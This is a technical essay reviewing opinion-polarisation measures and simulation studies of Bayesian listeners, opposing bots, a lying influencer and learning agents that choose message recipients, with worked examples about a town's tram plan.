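Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, asked 60 polarisation researchers to score how polarised 15 distributions of opinion were, from 0 to 100. Each distribution showed 100 people on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Among the 44 experts whose explanations could be sorted into themes, 77% mentioned clustering into groups, 43% mentioned extreme positions, 39% mentioned the distance between groups and 16% mentioned how evenly matched the groups were in size.

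Koudenburg and colleagues then fitted an index to the scores, which counts only pairs of people on opposite sides of neutral:

index = 1.07 × A + 1.35 × B + 1.98 × C

A, B and C are the percentages of pairs who are on opposite sides and two, three and four points apart, respectively. Sorting the tram town's opinions into five equal bins gives a score of 100 for the even split and 36 for the lopsided split.

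Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, used the same expert scores to compare several measures. They report agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks all the distributions as the experts did and −1 if it reverses their order. The Esteban–Ray index reached 0.89 with α = 0.8 but only 0.52 with α = 1.6, the value that Alvim and colleagues used.

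Their own measure starts from the least total distance that people would have to move to reach a common opinion. In the tram town, this distance is 10 at the start, because 50 people must move by 0.2. It is 40 in the even split but only 8 in the lopsided split, where ten people must move by 0.8. By this measure, the lopsided split is less polarised than the start, even though its variance is almost six times as high.

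A refined version, which gives large groups extra weight, matched the experts as well as the best Esteban–Ray index did, at 0.89. It also ranks the lopsided split below the start, while the Esteban–Ray index ranks it above. Expert judgement therefore doesn't settle how to classify a campaign that wins over nearly everyone but leaves a few people with views far from the majority's. A persuasive learning agent is likely to produce this result, and a researcher should describe it by giving the size and position of each group.

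The choice of measure also matters with real opinions. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares political attitudes across countries and finds that spread and two-peakedness don't consistently rise together. Their correlation was −0.31 in the main comparison and ranged from −0.25 to 0.44 on other issues. The peaks were too uncertain to rank countries by, but the low correlations are a reason not to substitute one measure for another. In the three studies of *A Polarized Discourse*, by contrast, the experts' index and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) correlated at about 0.88.

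### What the 2019 study measured

Nayak and colleagues tracked the total opinion for each message class, which is the mean opinion multiplied by the number of listeners, and used "polarize" for a rise in this total. Koudenburg and colleagues note that social psychologists once used "polarization" similarly, for groups that shift together towards an extreme. But Koudenburg's team told their experts to give a population united at one extreme a polarisation score of 0.

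A total is weak evidence about division unless it is close to its maximum. For a mean opinion of m, the variance can't exceed m × (1 − m). With a mean of 0.5, any variance up to 0.25 is possible, but with a mean of 0.9 it is at most 0.09.

An agent that eventually persuades everyone could still polarise the population in the process. Suppose a campaign moves residents' beliefs from 0.1 to 0.9, one resident at a time. The variance rises from 0 to 0.16 when half of them have moved, then falls back to 0 when all of them have. A researcher therefore needs the variance at every time step, because the final value alone would not show the temporary division.

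Nayak and colleagues also report that the average belief became stronger, with "low variance". This is the variance of a single belief curve, which they built by averaging everyone's evidence, so it doesn't measure how far apart the listeners are. If half the town has 18 units of evidence for the tram and 2 against, and the other half has the reverse, the average is 10 units on each side. That gives a narrow curve around 0.5, with a variance of 0.012, although nobody's opinion is near 0.5 and the variance between people is 0.16.

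Another problem is that the 2019 simulations had three message classes, so the variance of opinions about the agent's own class can miss a split between its rivals' supporters. If half the listeners fully support one rival and half fully support the other, everyone's opinion of the agent's class is 0, and the variance is also 0. Adding the variances for all three classes gives 0.5, which reveals the split. With three classes, a neutral opinion is one third for each class instead of 0.5.

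### Division without hostility

Two towns could be evenly split over the tram, with the same opinions and the same friendships, but with opponents who get on well in one town and can't stand each other in the other. Every measure above would give the two towns the same score. Even the "antagonism" in the Esteban–Ray index is an assumption about how people feel, calculated from group sizes and distances.

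The experts Koudenburg and colleagues consulted said that polarisation includes feelings towards the other side and the moral weight people give an issue, which a distribution of opinions can't show. Conflict can also arise when people merely believe their society is divided. The 2019 model can't represent hostility, since each listener gives every sender the same trust weight. A model in which listeners track each person's honesty could at least show whether the camps come to distrust each other.

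### What to report

A study of a learning agent should report both the mean and the variance at every time step. The mean shows whether the agent has persuaded people, and the variance shows whether their views have moved apart. Extremity shows whether people who agree have also become more extreme, and disagreement per link shows whether people who disagree are still in contact.

The study should also show the full distribution of opinions, because a variance of 0.04 could come from two camps at 0.3 and 0.7 or from a wide spread with no camps. If it includes an Esteban–Ray index, it should state α and the bins, and check whether the conclusion holds for other choices of each. *SimPol* (2026) lists nine ways of measuring polarisation on a single scale and likewise treats them as complementary.

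A researcher who combines several runs should calculate the variance within each run and then average the results. Suppose everyone ends at 0.9 in half the runs and at 0.1 in the other half. Every run ends in agreement, but pooling all the final opinions gives a variance of 0.16, which wrongly suggests that the population split. If she instead averages each listener's opinion over the runs first, everyone appears neutral, at 0.5.

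Belief strength belongs in the report as well, because two equally wide splits can differ in how easily they heal.

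## Finding out what happens without a learning agent

Suppose a simulated population ends up with a belief variance of 0.12 after a learning agent has steered messages through it. Before attributing that division to the agent, a researcher should run the same population twice more, once with no manipulator and once with a fixed source that sends as many messages as the agent but picks recipients at random. If the variance ends at 0.09 with no manipulator and 0.11 with the fixed source, the people produced most of the division themselves, the extra messages added 0.02, and learning added only 0.01. Nayak and colleagues compared their agent with random spreading. The run with no manipulator is easier to overlook, because one expects people who follow Bayes' rule to end up agreeing.

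### When Bayesian listeners agree

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the tram plan is good, and her neighbour Tom thinks it is 0.2. Both read a consultant's report that they consider twice as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad. Each doubles their odds, so Maya rises to 0.89 and Tom to 0.33. After ten independent reports of this kind, both are above 0.99.

The agents converge because they see the same evidence and agree on what it means. Danenberg (2026) reviews the classic results in *Bayesian Polarization*. In 1949 Doob proved that endless evidence makes a Bayesian certain of the truth if she initially gave it some probability and no other possibility would produce the same evidence. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff showed in 2013 that one shared piece of evidence can't move two Bayesians in opposite directions on a single question.

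Opinions can still move apart on the way to agreement. If Tom starts at 0.01 and Maya at 0.5, evidence favouring the tram by 9:1 takes Tom to 0.08 and Maya to 0.9. Both move towards the tram, but the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.82. A researcher who stopped the run there would record a higher variance and might blame whoever sent the evidence. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, rational people can polarise even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

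People also often disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose three friends speak for the tram and three against, and each independent remark doubles the odds for its side. Maya thinks the supporters made up their minds separately while the opponents all read one post. Starting from even odds, she multiplies by 8 for the supporters and divides by 2 for the opponents, which gives 4:1, or a probability of 0.8. Tom also starts from even odds but thinks the reverse, so he ends at 0.2. In a pre-registered experiment, *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* found that people's beliefs can polarise for this reason.

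If listeners who follow the counting rule all hear the same messages, their opinions approach the same message share. A population with a common feed would therefore converge without a learning agent.

### Evidence that links two questions

Danenberg's own result is about people with views on several questions. Suppose the town is also considering a congestion charge. Maya leans towards both plans and Tom leans against both. A study then shows that either both plans are good or both are bad, but not which. The table uses the probabilities from Danenberg's example.

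| Possibility | Maya before | Maya after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans good | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only the tram good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the charge good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither good | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Tram good, with or without the charge** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Maya and Tom both rule out the two mixed cases and scale up the probabilities of the other two. Maya becomes more confident in the tram and Tom less, and the same happens with the charge. The variance between their opinions of the tram rises from 0.016 to 0.063, although they read the same study and agreed on what it meant. More studies like it would not bring them closer, because "both good" and "neither good" predict the same findings, and Doob's theorem doesn't apply in that case.

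With two yes-or-no questions, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can permanently divide people on both. Danenberg finds three requirements for questions with more possible answers. The evidence must leave extreme answers possible in both directions on every question, must not indicate that the answers are generally high or generally low, and must not systematically pair a high answer on one question with a low answer on the other.

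This kind of division has limits. Maya and Tom each double their probability that both plans are good, so they move in the same direction on that combined question. Danenberg proves that no single piece of shared evidence can drive two Bayesians apart in the strictest sense, which covers combinations of answers as well as individual answers.

The listeners in the 2019 model have opinions on only one question, so this can't happen to them. But in a model with several linked issues, an honest study could divide a population even if no one was manipulating it.

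### Groups that learn whom to trust

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel found much stronger division in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (2018). They simulated groups of 50 people who want to know whether a claim is true. Each person can consult a private outside source, which on average is right about 60% of the time, and can hear from others in the group. Senders can say only that the claim is true or that it is false. A listener updates by Martins's formula for choosing between two options, but replaces the fixed reliability q with her trust in the sender, t, which is the share of the sender's statements she expects to be correct. If t is below 1/2, she thinks the sender is usually wrong, so she treats the message as evidence for the opposite. She trusts a sender more after hearing what she already believed, and less after hearing the contrary.

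Suppose a stranger tells Maya and Tom three times that the tram is a good idea. Maya again starts at 0.8 and Tom at 0.2, and both regard every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so t = 0.5. The first remark changes neither belief, but Maya's trust in the stranger rises to 0.6 and Tom's falls to 0.4. Because their trust now differs, the second and third remarks move their beliefs in opposite directions, Maya's to 0.86 and then 0.93, and Tom's to 0.14 and then 0.07.

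Pallavicini and colleagues tried five sets of starting beliefs, from undecided to strongly divided, with three patterns of trust. They then varied trust more finely, testing 285 kinds of group in all. Every kind polarised to some degree, and most reached the maximum, with everybody certain and the group split between opposite answers. Undecided groups split evenly, while groups that leaned towards the truth ended with a larger camp on that side. As on Martins's grid, the groups polarised without a manipulator.

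The outcome depends on trust. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) describes an earlier run of the same program on 1,000 networks whose members had no outside sources, mostly trusted one another and leaned very slightly towards the claim. Within ten rounds, nearly everyone was certain the claim was true. This one-sided shift also happened without a manipulator.

### Whether such listeners are rational

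Pallavicini and colleagues doubt that fully rational people would behave like this. They argue that their simulated people cannot respond to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged the matter. If many independent people disagree with Maya, she has a reason to suspect her own reasoning, but under the update rule she can conclude that the others are unreliable. They also tested simpler explanations. When they stopped people from updating their trust in each other, the groups still polarised, but more slowly. A person who reaches complete certainty can never change her mind under Bayes' rule, but this only makes an existing split permanent.

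Olsson replies that adding higher-order evidence in the way they propose would not prevent polarisation. He attributes the division to the way people in the model judge a sender partly by whether they expected the message, and allow for senders who are systematically wrong. Neither seems foolish, and Olsson cites experiments in which people trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim. He adds that discussions which polarise a group often improve its beliefs overall. For example, if 50 undecided people become 35 who are certain of the truth and 15 who are certain of the opposite, the average probability they give to the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

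The reply leaves a more basic problem, which is that these people update belief and trust as if the two were unrelated. The stranger's remarks fit two explanations equally well. Either the tram is a good idea and he is reliable, or it is a bad idea and he is reliably wrong. A Bayesian who kept both explanations in mind would stay at her starting belief however often he repeated himself, so Maya would remain at 0.8 and Tom at 0.2. The growing gap in that example comes entirely from ignoring the connection between belief and trust. Runs with fixed trust avoid this error, but people who start by distrusting a source still treat its messages as evidence for the opposite. The simulation is therefore good evidence about a plausible shortcut, but weaker evidence that perfect reasoners would polarise so readily.

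Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, raises a different difficulty about predictable changes of belief. A standard Bayesian can never expect her belief to move in a particular direction, because she would already have made the move. Before a friend speaks, for example, Maya may be at 0.5 and expect to move to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that people's beliefs often do change predictably as they sort themselves into ideological groups. Dorst accepts this and rejects the standard assumptions instead of calling people irrational. The restriction on standard Bayesians applies only to what the listener can foresee, so a source that knows which messages it will send can often predict where her belief will end up.

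### Reading ambiguous evidence to suit oneself

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence in line with what you already believe. *Confirmation bias in social networks* (Fernandes, 2023) shows that it can lead people to a shared error rather than divide them. Everyone in the model sees the same public signals, some of which are ambiguous. People interpret the ambiguous ones with a bias towards their current view, then average their evidence with their friends'.

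In an extreme case, people always read an ambiguous signal as support for the side they lean towards. Suppose 30% of signals are ambiguous and 60% of the clear ones favour the tram, so clear favourable signals make up 42% of the total. Somebody who leans towards the tram counts the ambiguous 30% as favourable too and settles at 0.72, while somebody who leans against it settles at 0.42. The correct value is 0.6. Somebody who decided each ambiguous signal by coin toss would come closer, settling at 0.57.

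On their own, Maya and Tom could settle at different values. Fernandes finds that in a network where everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of contacts, the whole society settles on one of those two values. It always settles on the less mistaken one if the clear evidence is lopsided enough and ambiguity is rare enough. For instance, with 80% of clear signals in favour, even a sceptic would see 56% of signals as favourable and change sides.

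In his simulations, a few people with mildly partisan starting views made the better outcome more likely, because they counteracted misleading early signals. Strong partisans made it less likely. In some networks, partisans willing to exchange opinions with the other side also made it less likely.

### Adding two opposed bots

The effect of a fixed source is clearest in a population that would otherwise agree. Azzimonti and Fernandes prove that in their model, if everyone is connected at least indirectly and the bots have no influence, everyone eventually learns the truth, and both misinformation and polarisation go to zero.

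At each step, a person receives one honest signal, s, which is 1 if it favours the view and 0 if it doesn't. She then updates her evidence in favour:

new evidence = (1 − ω) × (own evidence + s) + ω × average evidence of her contacts

She updates her evidence against in the same way, with 1 − s in place of s. Azzimonti and Fernandes set ω, the weight she gives her contacts, at 0.5. Each link is active half the time, and a person with no active contacts relies on the honest signal alone.

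Bots are contacts that ignore everyone else. At every step, one bot adds 25 units to its evidence in favour and the other adds 25 units to its evidence against. An honest signal adds only one unit. Because people pass on amounts of evidence, a bot that has been running for a while outweighs everyone else. Suppose Maya has 5 units on each side and gets an unfavourable honest signal. Her active contacts are a friend with 5 units on each side and a bot with 251 for and 1 against. Averaging her evidence with theirs gives her 66.5 units for and 4.5 against, an opinion of 0.94. Averaging their opinions with the same weights would have given her only 0.60.

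Azzimonti and Fernandes built an artificial network of 3,991 people and 87,134 links to match the clustering and other features of a Twitter dataset. They picked about 600 people (15%) at random to be followers who can't recognise a bot. Each followed one of two bots, also chosen at random. They simulated 1,233 of these random placements for 1,000 steps each, with the truth set at 0.5.

Averaged over the last 200 steps, the results were:

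| Measure | Mean over all runs | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation (at most 0.25) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Polarisation (at most 1) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Misinformation here is the average squared distance between people's opinions and the truth. Polarisation is an Esteban–Ray index with α = 0.5 and seven bins.

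The simulated people start evenly spread over the seven bins, which by the same formula gives a polarisation of about 0.35. This falls to 0.08 with the bots and would have fallen to zero without them, so the bots are responsible for the 0.08 that remains. The run without a manipulator matters because a researcher who compared only the beginning and end of the run with bots would wrongly conclude that they had reduced polarisation.

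That is still a small amount of division, and the bots did far more to shift whole populations. Misinformation is the variance of opinions within a run plus the squared distance of the run's average opinion from the truth. The average opinion had a standard deviation of 0.28 across runs, which alone contributes 0.28² = 0.078. Even allowing for rounding, this leaves an average variance within runs of less than 0.01. In most runs, then, people held similar wrong opinions, on the side of whichever bot was luckier.

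### How reach and position change the result

Azzimonti and Fernandes used a regression to separate the effects of the bots' positions. They measured a bot's reach by its PageRank, which is high when many people listen to the bot, especially people who have many listeners themselves. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Polarisation | Misinformation |
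|---|---|---|
| Average reach of the two bots | +0.32 | −0.22 |
| Difference in reach between the bots | −0.75 | +0.87 |
| Average audience of the bots' followers | +0.15 | −0.12 |

Two strong, evenly matched bots divide people. When one is much better placed, it pulls nearly everyone towards its own side, so polarisation falls and misinformation rises. The change in polarisation is 0.75 standard deviations, which is only about 0.015 in absolute terms, while misinformation rises by about 0.05. A learning agent that outperforms its rivals is like the better-placed bot, so it would probably also shift people towards one side.

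Polarisation and misinformation also rose as the bots' output increased from 0.5 to 25 units per step, but hardly changed between 25 and 625. Ten bots producing 5 units each caused about 20% more polarisation than two bots producing 25 each, although each side's total output was the same. With more bots, neither side was likely to gain a large advantage by luck. Doubling the share of followers to 30% also raised polarisation. A fair test of learning must therefore give the fixed source the same output and number of direct contacts as the learning agent.

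Some of the findings depend on placing the truth exactly halfway between the bots' positions. Evenly matched bots then offset each other and leave beliefs near the truth, and more bots or more followers even appear to reduce misinformation. When Azzimonti and Fernandes moved the truth to 0.8, this benefit disappeared and misinformation reached about 0.6 in the worst runs. The pattern for polarisation stayed much the same.

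Azzimonti and Fernandes also let people ignore contacts whose opinions differed too much from their own. This reduced both polarisation and misinformation, and stricter limits reduced both further. People who ignored the bots early on relied on honest signals, and their opinions converged around the truth. Azzimonti and Fernandes warn that the result depends on starting opinions being evenly spread. It also depends on the honest signals, which the 2019 model doesn't have.

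### A liar among people who judge honesty

Kainz and colleagues simulate 50 people who gossip about one another's honesty and judge each message by the credibility rule described earlier. This makes a manipulator's task harder than that of the bots, whose followers never suspect them. Forty-nine of the people are ordinary, and their honesty ranges in equal steps from 2% to 100%. The other, the mass influencer, always lies and tries to gain a reputation for honesty. Each lie has a 10% chance of giving the liar away.

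The influencer praises itself to five or six people at a time, while an ordinary person addresses about three. In private it flatters dishonest people, who then speak well of it. It chooses its targets cleverly but never improves its method, so it counts as a fixed source.

Kainz and colleagues produced three kinds of network by varying how strongly people preferred to talk to acquaintances. A preference for acquaintances produced a small-world network, a stronger preference produced rings and chains in which people talked mainly to one or two others, and no preference produced a dense network in which everyone talked to everyone. In the main condition, people also preferred to talk about those they already knew or had heard about. In the other condition, ordinary people chose whom to talk about at random. Kainz and colleagues ran each combination of network and condition 100 times for 300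 rounds. The table shows the reputation of the completely dishonest member, which would be 0 if everyone judged correctly.

| Network | Ordinary liar, familiar topics | Influencer, familiar topics | Influencer, random topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | about 0.4 | often above 0.95, commonly above 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Ring | about 0.4, sometimes near 1 | sometimes near 1, often below 0.2 | about 0.2 |
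| Dense | about 0.4 | mostly 0.5 to 0.95 | about 0.1 |

Comparing the influencer with an ordinary liar separates the effect of its strategy from the effect of lying. Kainz and colleagues also tested 16 combinations of the strategy's parts on the small-world network. The larger audience mattered most. With that audience, constant self-praise alone or constant flattery alone did worse than ordinary lying, but the two together did best of all. A study of a learning agent needs the same kind of test, because the agent might succeed merely by reaching more people.

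The influencer's success divided people only in the ring networks. People near the influencer admired it, while those at the far end of a long chain heard mostly from one another and remained unconvinced. In small-world networks, individuals changed their minds often, but the group mostly agreed at any given time. People in dense networks moved slowly towards a shared, mistaken view. Kainz and colleagues' polarisation measure shows how far disagreement is concentrated on one or a few people. It isn't a variance, so its values can't be compared with those in the bot study.

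### Spreading attention as a defence

Choosing topics at random ruined the influencer's reputation, even though it stayed at the centre of the network and took part in as many conversations as before. People now spent much of their time discussing others, so they learned who else was honest and could use those people's judgements to check what the influencer said. Its reputation fell well below 0.5, the value for somebody about whom nothing is known, so people had learned that it was dishonest and had not merely lost interest in it.

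The defence can work without everyone taking part. In small-world networks, the influencer's average reputation fell even when only 25% of people chose topics at random. Those people judged the influencer most accurately, but the others' judgements improved too. The benefit was smaller in dense networks. In rings, the average reputation was already low, and the share of people choosing random topics made little difference.

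This is encouraging, but the simulated conditions are favourable. There is only one manipulator, some of its lies are detectable, and people can learn from every other topic whom to believe. A campaigner who sends selected but true messages would give no such signs of dishonesty. In the 2019 model, listeners never judge a sender's honesty, so a wider range of topics could help them only by diluting the campaign.

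### When careful listeners do worse

Judging messages carefully can also backfire, according to *Learning in a Post-Truth World*. Suppose the tram is a good idea and 100 messages about it reach the town. Of these, 75 are honest and right 60% of the time, so 45 favour the tram and 30 oppose it. The other 25 are planted; 9 favour it and 16 oppose it. That makes 54 messages in favour and 46 against.

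Naive listeners take every message at face value and average their beliefs. Since 54 of the 100 messages favour the tram, they all end up correctly supporting it. Sophisticated listeners know that a quarter of the messages are planted, but not which side planted more of them. They realise that the tram could be a good idea, but that a bad one could also get 54 favourable messages, 30 of them honest and 24 planted. They consider both explanations equally likely, so they keep the opinions they started with, and supporters and opponents can each dismiss the other side's evidence as planted.

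If every split of the planted messages between the sides is equally likely, the second explanation is available whenever at least 60% of them oppose the truth, which happens 40% of the time. Naive listeners go wrong only when at least 80% of them oppose the truth, which happens 20% of the time. The sophisticated society therefore fails twice as often as the naive one. When honest messages are right 60% of the time, it has this disadvantage only if planted messages exceed about 17% of the total. Below that level, both societies learn the truth.

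However, *Learning in a Post-Truth World* counts a society as failing if anyone in it reaches the wrong answer. When the naive society fails, the planted messages have led everyone to the wrong answer. When the sophisticated society fails in this example, the same messages leave people divided, with the views they started with. If those views were evenly balanced, half the people are still right. On average, 20% of people end up wrong in either society.

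## Setting up the learning agent

The learning agent in the 2019 model only decides who receives messages. Its source sends two new messages per step, always of the same class, and the agent chooses which neighbour gets them. The agent also chooses recipients for carriers (listeners who have just picked one of its messages from their feeds) through recommendations attached to those messages.

Nayak and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose feed contains four campaign messages and whose opinion of the agent's class is 0.5. She picks any given message with probability 0.9/4 = 0.225 and then forwards it half the time, so the chance that she sends it in a given step is about 0.11. The agent can't raise that figure directly. It can only make sure the message goes to Bob, who is influential, and not to Dave.

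This small power adds up because carriers send far more messages than the source does. Suppose a third of the campaign messages in every feed belong to the agent's class, and every listener's opinion of the class is also a third. In a network of 1,000 listeners, about 300 pick one of the agent's messages in each step and about 100 forward it, while the source sends only two. The rivals' messages spread just as readily, but carriers send them to random neighbours. The agent's advantage therefore comes from directing where carriers send its messages, and it depends on carriers always following the recommendation.

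The agent's goal is the highest expected total opinion of its class at the end of the run, after 100 steps.

### Agents that make other choices

Other researchers have let their agents choose what to say. Siahkali, Samadi and Kebriaei (2024), in *Towards Opinion Shaping*, trained an agent to set the opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, that 10 to 20 bots express to 200 users. In the family of models they build on, people tend to ignore views far from their own, so a bot that always argued for the target of 1 might influence no one. The trained bots started near the users' average opinion and moved gradually towards 1. The reward may partly explain this gradual approach, since it gave more weight to late changes in opinion than to early ones.

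Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) also let a learning agent choose content in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*. The agent set the views that two propagators expressed to eight users on three items at once, while a recommendation system connected only people with similar enough views. They compared the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines whole plans and keeps the best. Under one of their two similarity rules, users ended up an average of 0.094 from the target opinions with the learning agent and 0.143 with the evolutionary algorithm. But the learning agent needed 3,000 iterations, compared with 272 for the evolutionary algorithm.

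An agent can also choose when to post. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2018), the agent controls only a user's posting rate over time, and it is rewarded for keeping her latest post near the top of her followers' feeds. This would help less in the 2019 model, where a listener picks at random from the campaign messages among her last 20 messages, so the one nearest the top is no more likely to be picked than the others.

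A third kind of agent chooses targets. Education News Canada (2025) reports that Zareer and Selmic used a form of Q-learning to decide where to place bots in a network, with data from about four million Twitter accounts that had expressed views on vaccination. Wang et al. (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, find the exact best set of people to influence without learning, even in networks with tens of millions of nodes.

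### A planner with a budget

*Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning* (Borkar and Reiffers-Masson, 2019) describes an agent that chooses whom to target, and is a useful contrast to the work Nayak and colleagues published the same year. The agent is a planner that divides a fixed budget among the people it can reach, to encourage a public-spirited habit such as taking the bus.

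The population has three groups. Stubborn people never change their opinions. Uncontrolled people copy the opinion of a randomly chosen contact whenever they update. Controlled people do the same, except that with probability α they respond to the planner instead and adopt an opinion that depends on how much the planner spends on them. On average, the opinion of a controlled person settles at

α × (opinion bought by the spending) + (1 − α) × (average settled opinion of her contacts)

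In their tests, α was 0.6 and spending u on somebody bought an opinion of u/(u + 0.1). Suppose Maya is a controlled person whose contacts settle at an average of 0.3. If the planner spends 0.1 on her, it buys an opinion of 0.5, and she settles at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. If it spends four times as much, it buys an opinion of 0.8, and she settles at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is only about 43% higher.

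Money spent on Maya also affects the people who copy her, and the people who copy them. To calculate these effects, the planner would need to know how often each person consults each contact, but it can only observe who consults whom. When Maya consults Tom, the planner updates its estimates of how spending on each person affects her. For example, if it estimates that spending on Priya affects Tom, it raises its estimate of the effect on Maya too. It also shifts the budget towards the people with the largest estimated total effect, but more slowly than it updates these estimates.

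Borkar and Reiffers-Masson preferred this method to Q-learning because of the budget. Q-learning looks for the best action in each state separately, but the planner can't choose separately for Maya and Priya, because money spent on one is no longer available for the other. They proved that the planner's allocation converges to the best one. After 100 iterations on three real networks of 34 to 75 nodes, it came within 1% of the best possible total in at least three-quarters of the runs.

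Their planner and the 2019 agent both try to maximise total opinion. The planner looks for one allocation it can keep permanently, because opinions in its model settle at values that don't depend on where they started. The 2019 agent has no budget and must choose again at every step, since each message changes the effect of the next one. The people in its model also have belief strengths, unlike those in the planner's model.

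### From a diagram of causes to a decision

Nayak and colleagues describe their simulation as a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a second network, separate from the social one, whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four groups of quantities:

- the beliefs, which are each listener's evidence for every class
- the feeds, which hold each listener's last 20 messages
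- the chosen messages, which are the classes of the messages that listeners pick in the current step
- the actions, which are the neighbours to whom they would send them.

The diagram needs only two time slices, one for the present step and one for the next, because the same rules apply at every step. In the earlier forwarding example, Maya's feed and opinion both favour the tram at 0.6. Allowing for personal messages, the chance that she sends a favourable message in a given step is 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32. If her action is to send it to Tom, his evidence for the tram grows by his trust weight in the next slice, and the message appears at the top of his feed. Arrows therefore run from feeds to chosen messages, and from beliefs, chosen messages and actions to the next beliefs and feeds. The probabilities for the next slice can be worked out from the present slice without knowing the history.

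Nayak and colleagues turn this description into a decision problem by making the actions a choice instead of a random event and adding the final total opinion as the quantity to maximise. The result is an influence diagram. At each of the 100 steps, the agent sees everyone's beliefs and the class of the message each person has just picked, and then chooses the actions, so it doesn't have to fix a plan for all the steps in advance.

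They also remove the feeds, on the grounds that the agent can't observe them. If Maya and Tom have the same beliefs, but her feed is full of the agent's messages and his contains none, she is much more likely to forward one soon. Without the feeds, the agent treats them as equally likely to do so.

Even the reduced problem is far too large to solve exactly. To compare two choices, the agent would have to average over everything that might happen afterwards. In a network of 1,000 nodes with three campaign classes and personal messages, there are roughly 10^600 combinations of chosen messages in a single step. There are also too many choices to compare, because 300 carriers with six neighbours each could send their messages in about 10^233 ways. Both numbers multiply with every further step. Nayak and colleagues therefore need a simple estimate of what each message achieves.

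### How much one message gains

As described earlier, one new message moves a listener's opinion a fraction w/(f × S + w) of the way towards 1, where f is her forgetting factor, w her trust weight and S her belief strength. The full distance to 1 is 1 minus her opinion, so if no other campaign message arrives in the same step, her opinion rises by

gain = w × (1 − opinion) / (f × S + w)

The table gives the gain for several listeners when f and w both equal 1 and there are two classes, so 0.5 is neutral.

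| Listener | Opinion | Belief strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, weak belief | 0.5 | 2 | 0.167 |
| Neutral, strong belief | 0.5 | 20 | 0.024 |
| Opposed, weak belief | 0.1 | 2 | 0.300 |
| Opposed, strong belief | 0.1 | 20 | 0.043 |
| Supportive, weak belief | 0.9 | 2 | 0.033 |

A low trust weight has the same effect as a strong belief, so a neutral listener with a belief strength of 2 and a trust weight of 0.1 also gains only 0.024.

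Nayak and colleagues use this gain as the reward for sending a message. They justify it with a simplified model in which only one message circulates, passing from person to person. Forgetting alone doesn't change an opinion, so only the person who has just received the message has her opinion changed. The rise in total opinion over the run is then exactly the sum of the gains along the message's path. In the full model, many messages arrive at once and the sum is only approximate.

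They remark that the best person to write to, for an agent that looks only one step ahead, is someone with a weak and neutral opinion. This seems to contradict the table, where the opposed listener with a weak belief gains almost twice as much as the neutral one. The results differ because they fix the listener's evidence for the agent's class, a, at 1. A listener with one unit of evidence for the class and an opinion of 0.1 must have nine units against it, so her belief strength is 10 and her gain is 0.9/11 = 0.082. A neutral listener with one unit for the class has a belief strength of 2 and gains 0.167. With a held at 1, the gain peaks at an opinion of 0.41, close to the one half they give.

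So in this model, a large amount of opposing evidence makes people hard to move, but opposition alone does not. The algorithms use the full formula, and they will favour an opponent over a neutral listener when the two have equally strong beliefs.

This also affects whether the agent divides people. Suppose Maya has an opinion of 0.1 and Tom has 0.5, both with a belief strength of 2. The agent gains more by writing to Maya, which raises her opinion to 0.4 and cuts the variance between them from 0.04 to 0.0025. But if Maya's belief strength is 20, the agent gains more by writing to Tom. His opinion rises to 0.67 and the variance doubles to 0.08. The reward is defined the same way in both cases and doesn't include disagreement, so any division is a side effect of how strongly opponents hold their beliefs.

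### Why two carriers should avoid the same person

A second message to the same person in the same step achieves less than the first. Two messages together gain

2 × w × (1 − opinion) / (f × S + 2 × w)

If both messages go to one neutral listener with a belief strength of 2, and f and w are both 1, the gain is 0.25. If they go to two such listeners instead, the gain is 0.167 from each, or 0.333 in total. Two carriers who each choose between these listeners by tossing a coin will pick the same one half the time, so their combined gain averages (0.25 + 0.333)/2 = 0.292.

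The loss matters most when both carriers can see who is easier to persuade. Suppose Tom is neutral with a belief strength of 2, and Priya is neutral with 2.5. One message gains 0.167 with Tom and 0.143 with Priya. If each carrier picks the better option without knowing the other's choice, both write to Tom and gain 0.25 in total. One message to each listener would have gained 0.310. In a real network with many mutual friends, this could lead dozens of carriers to write to the same person.

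If the carriers can't coordinate, they do best by choosing at random with suitable odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Let R(T,P) be the total gain if one message goes to each listener, R(T,T) the gain if both go to Tom, and R(P,P) the gain if both go to Priya, which is 0.222. The expected gain is highest when each carrier picks Tom with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (R(T,P) − R(T,T)) / (R(T,P) − R(P,P)))

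Here p is 0.59 and the expected gain is 0.274, more than the 0.25 from both choosing Tom but less than the 0.310 they could get by coordinating. Nayak and colleagues derive this formula in their appendix. Their main text has a sign error, with R(T,P) + R(P,P) in place of the last difference, which would give a probability of 0.90 and an expected gain of 0.260.

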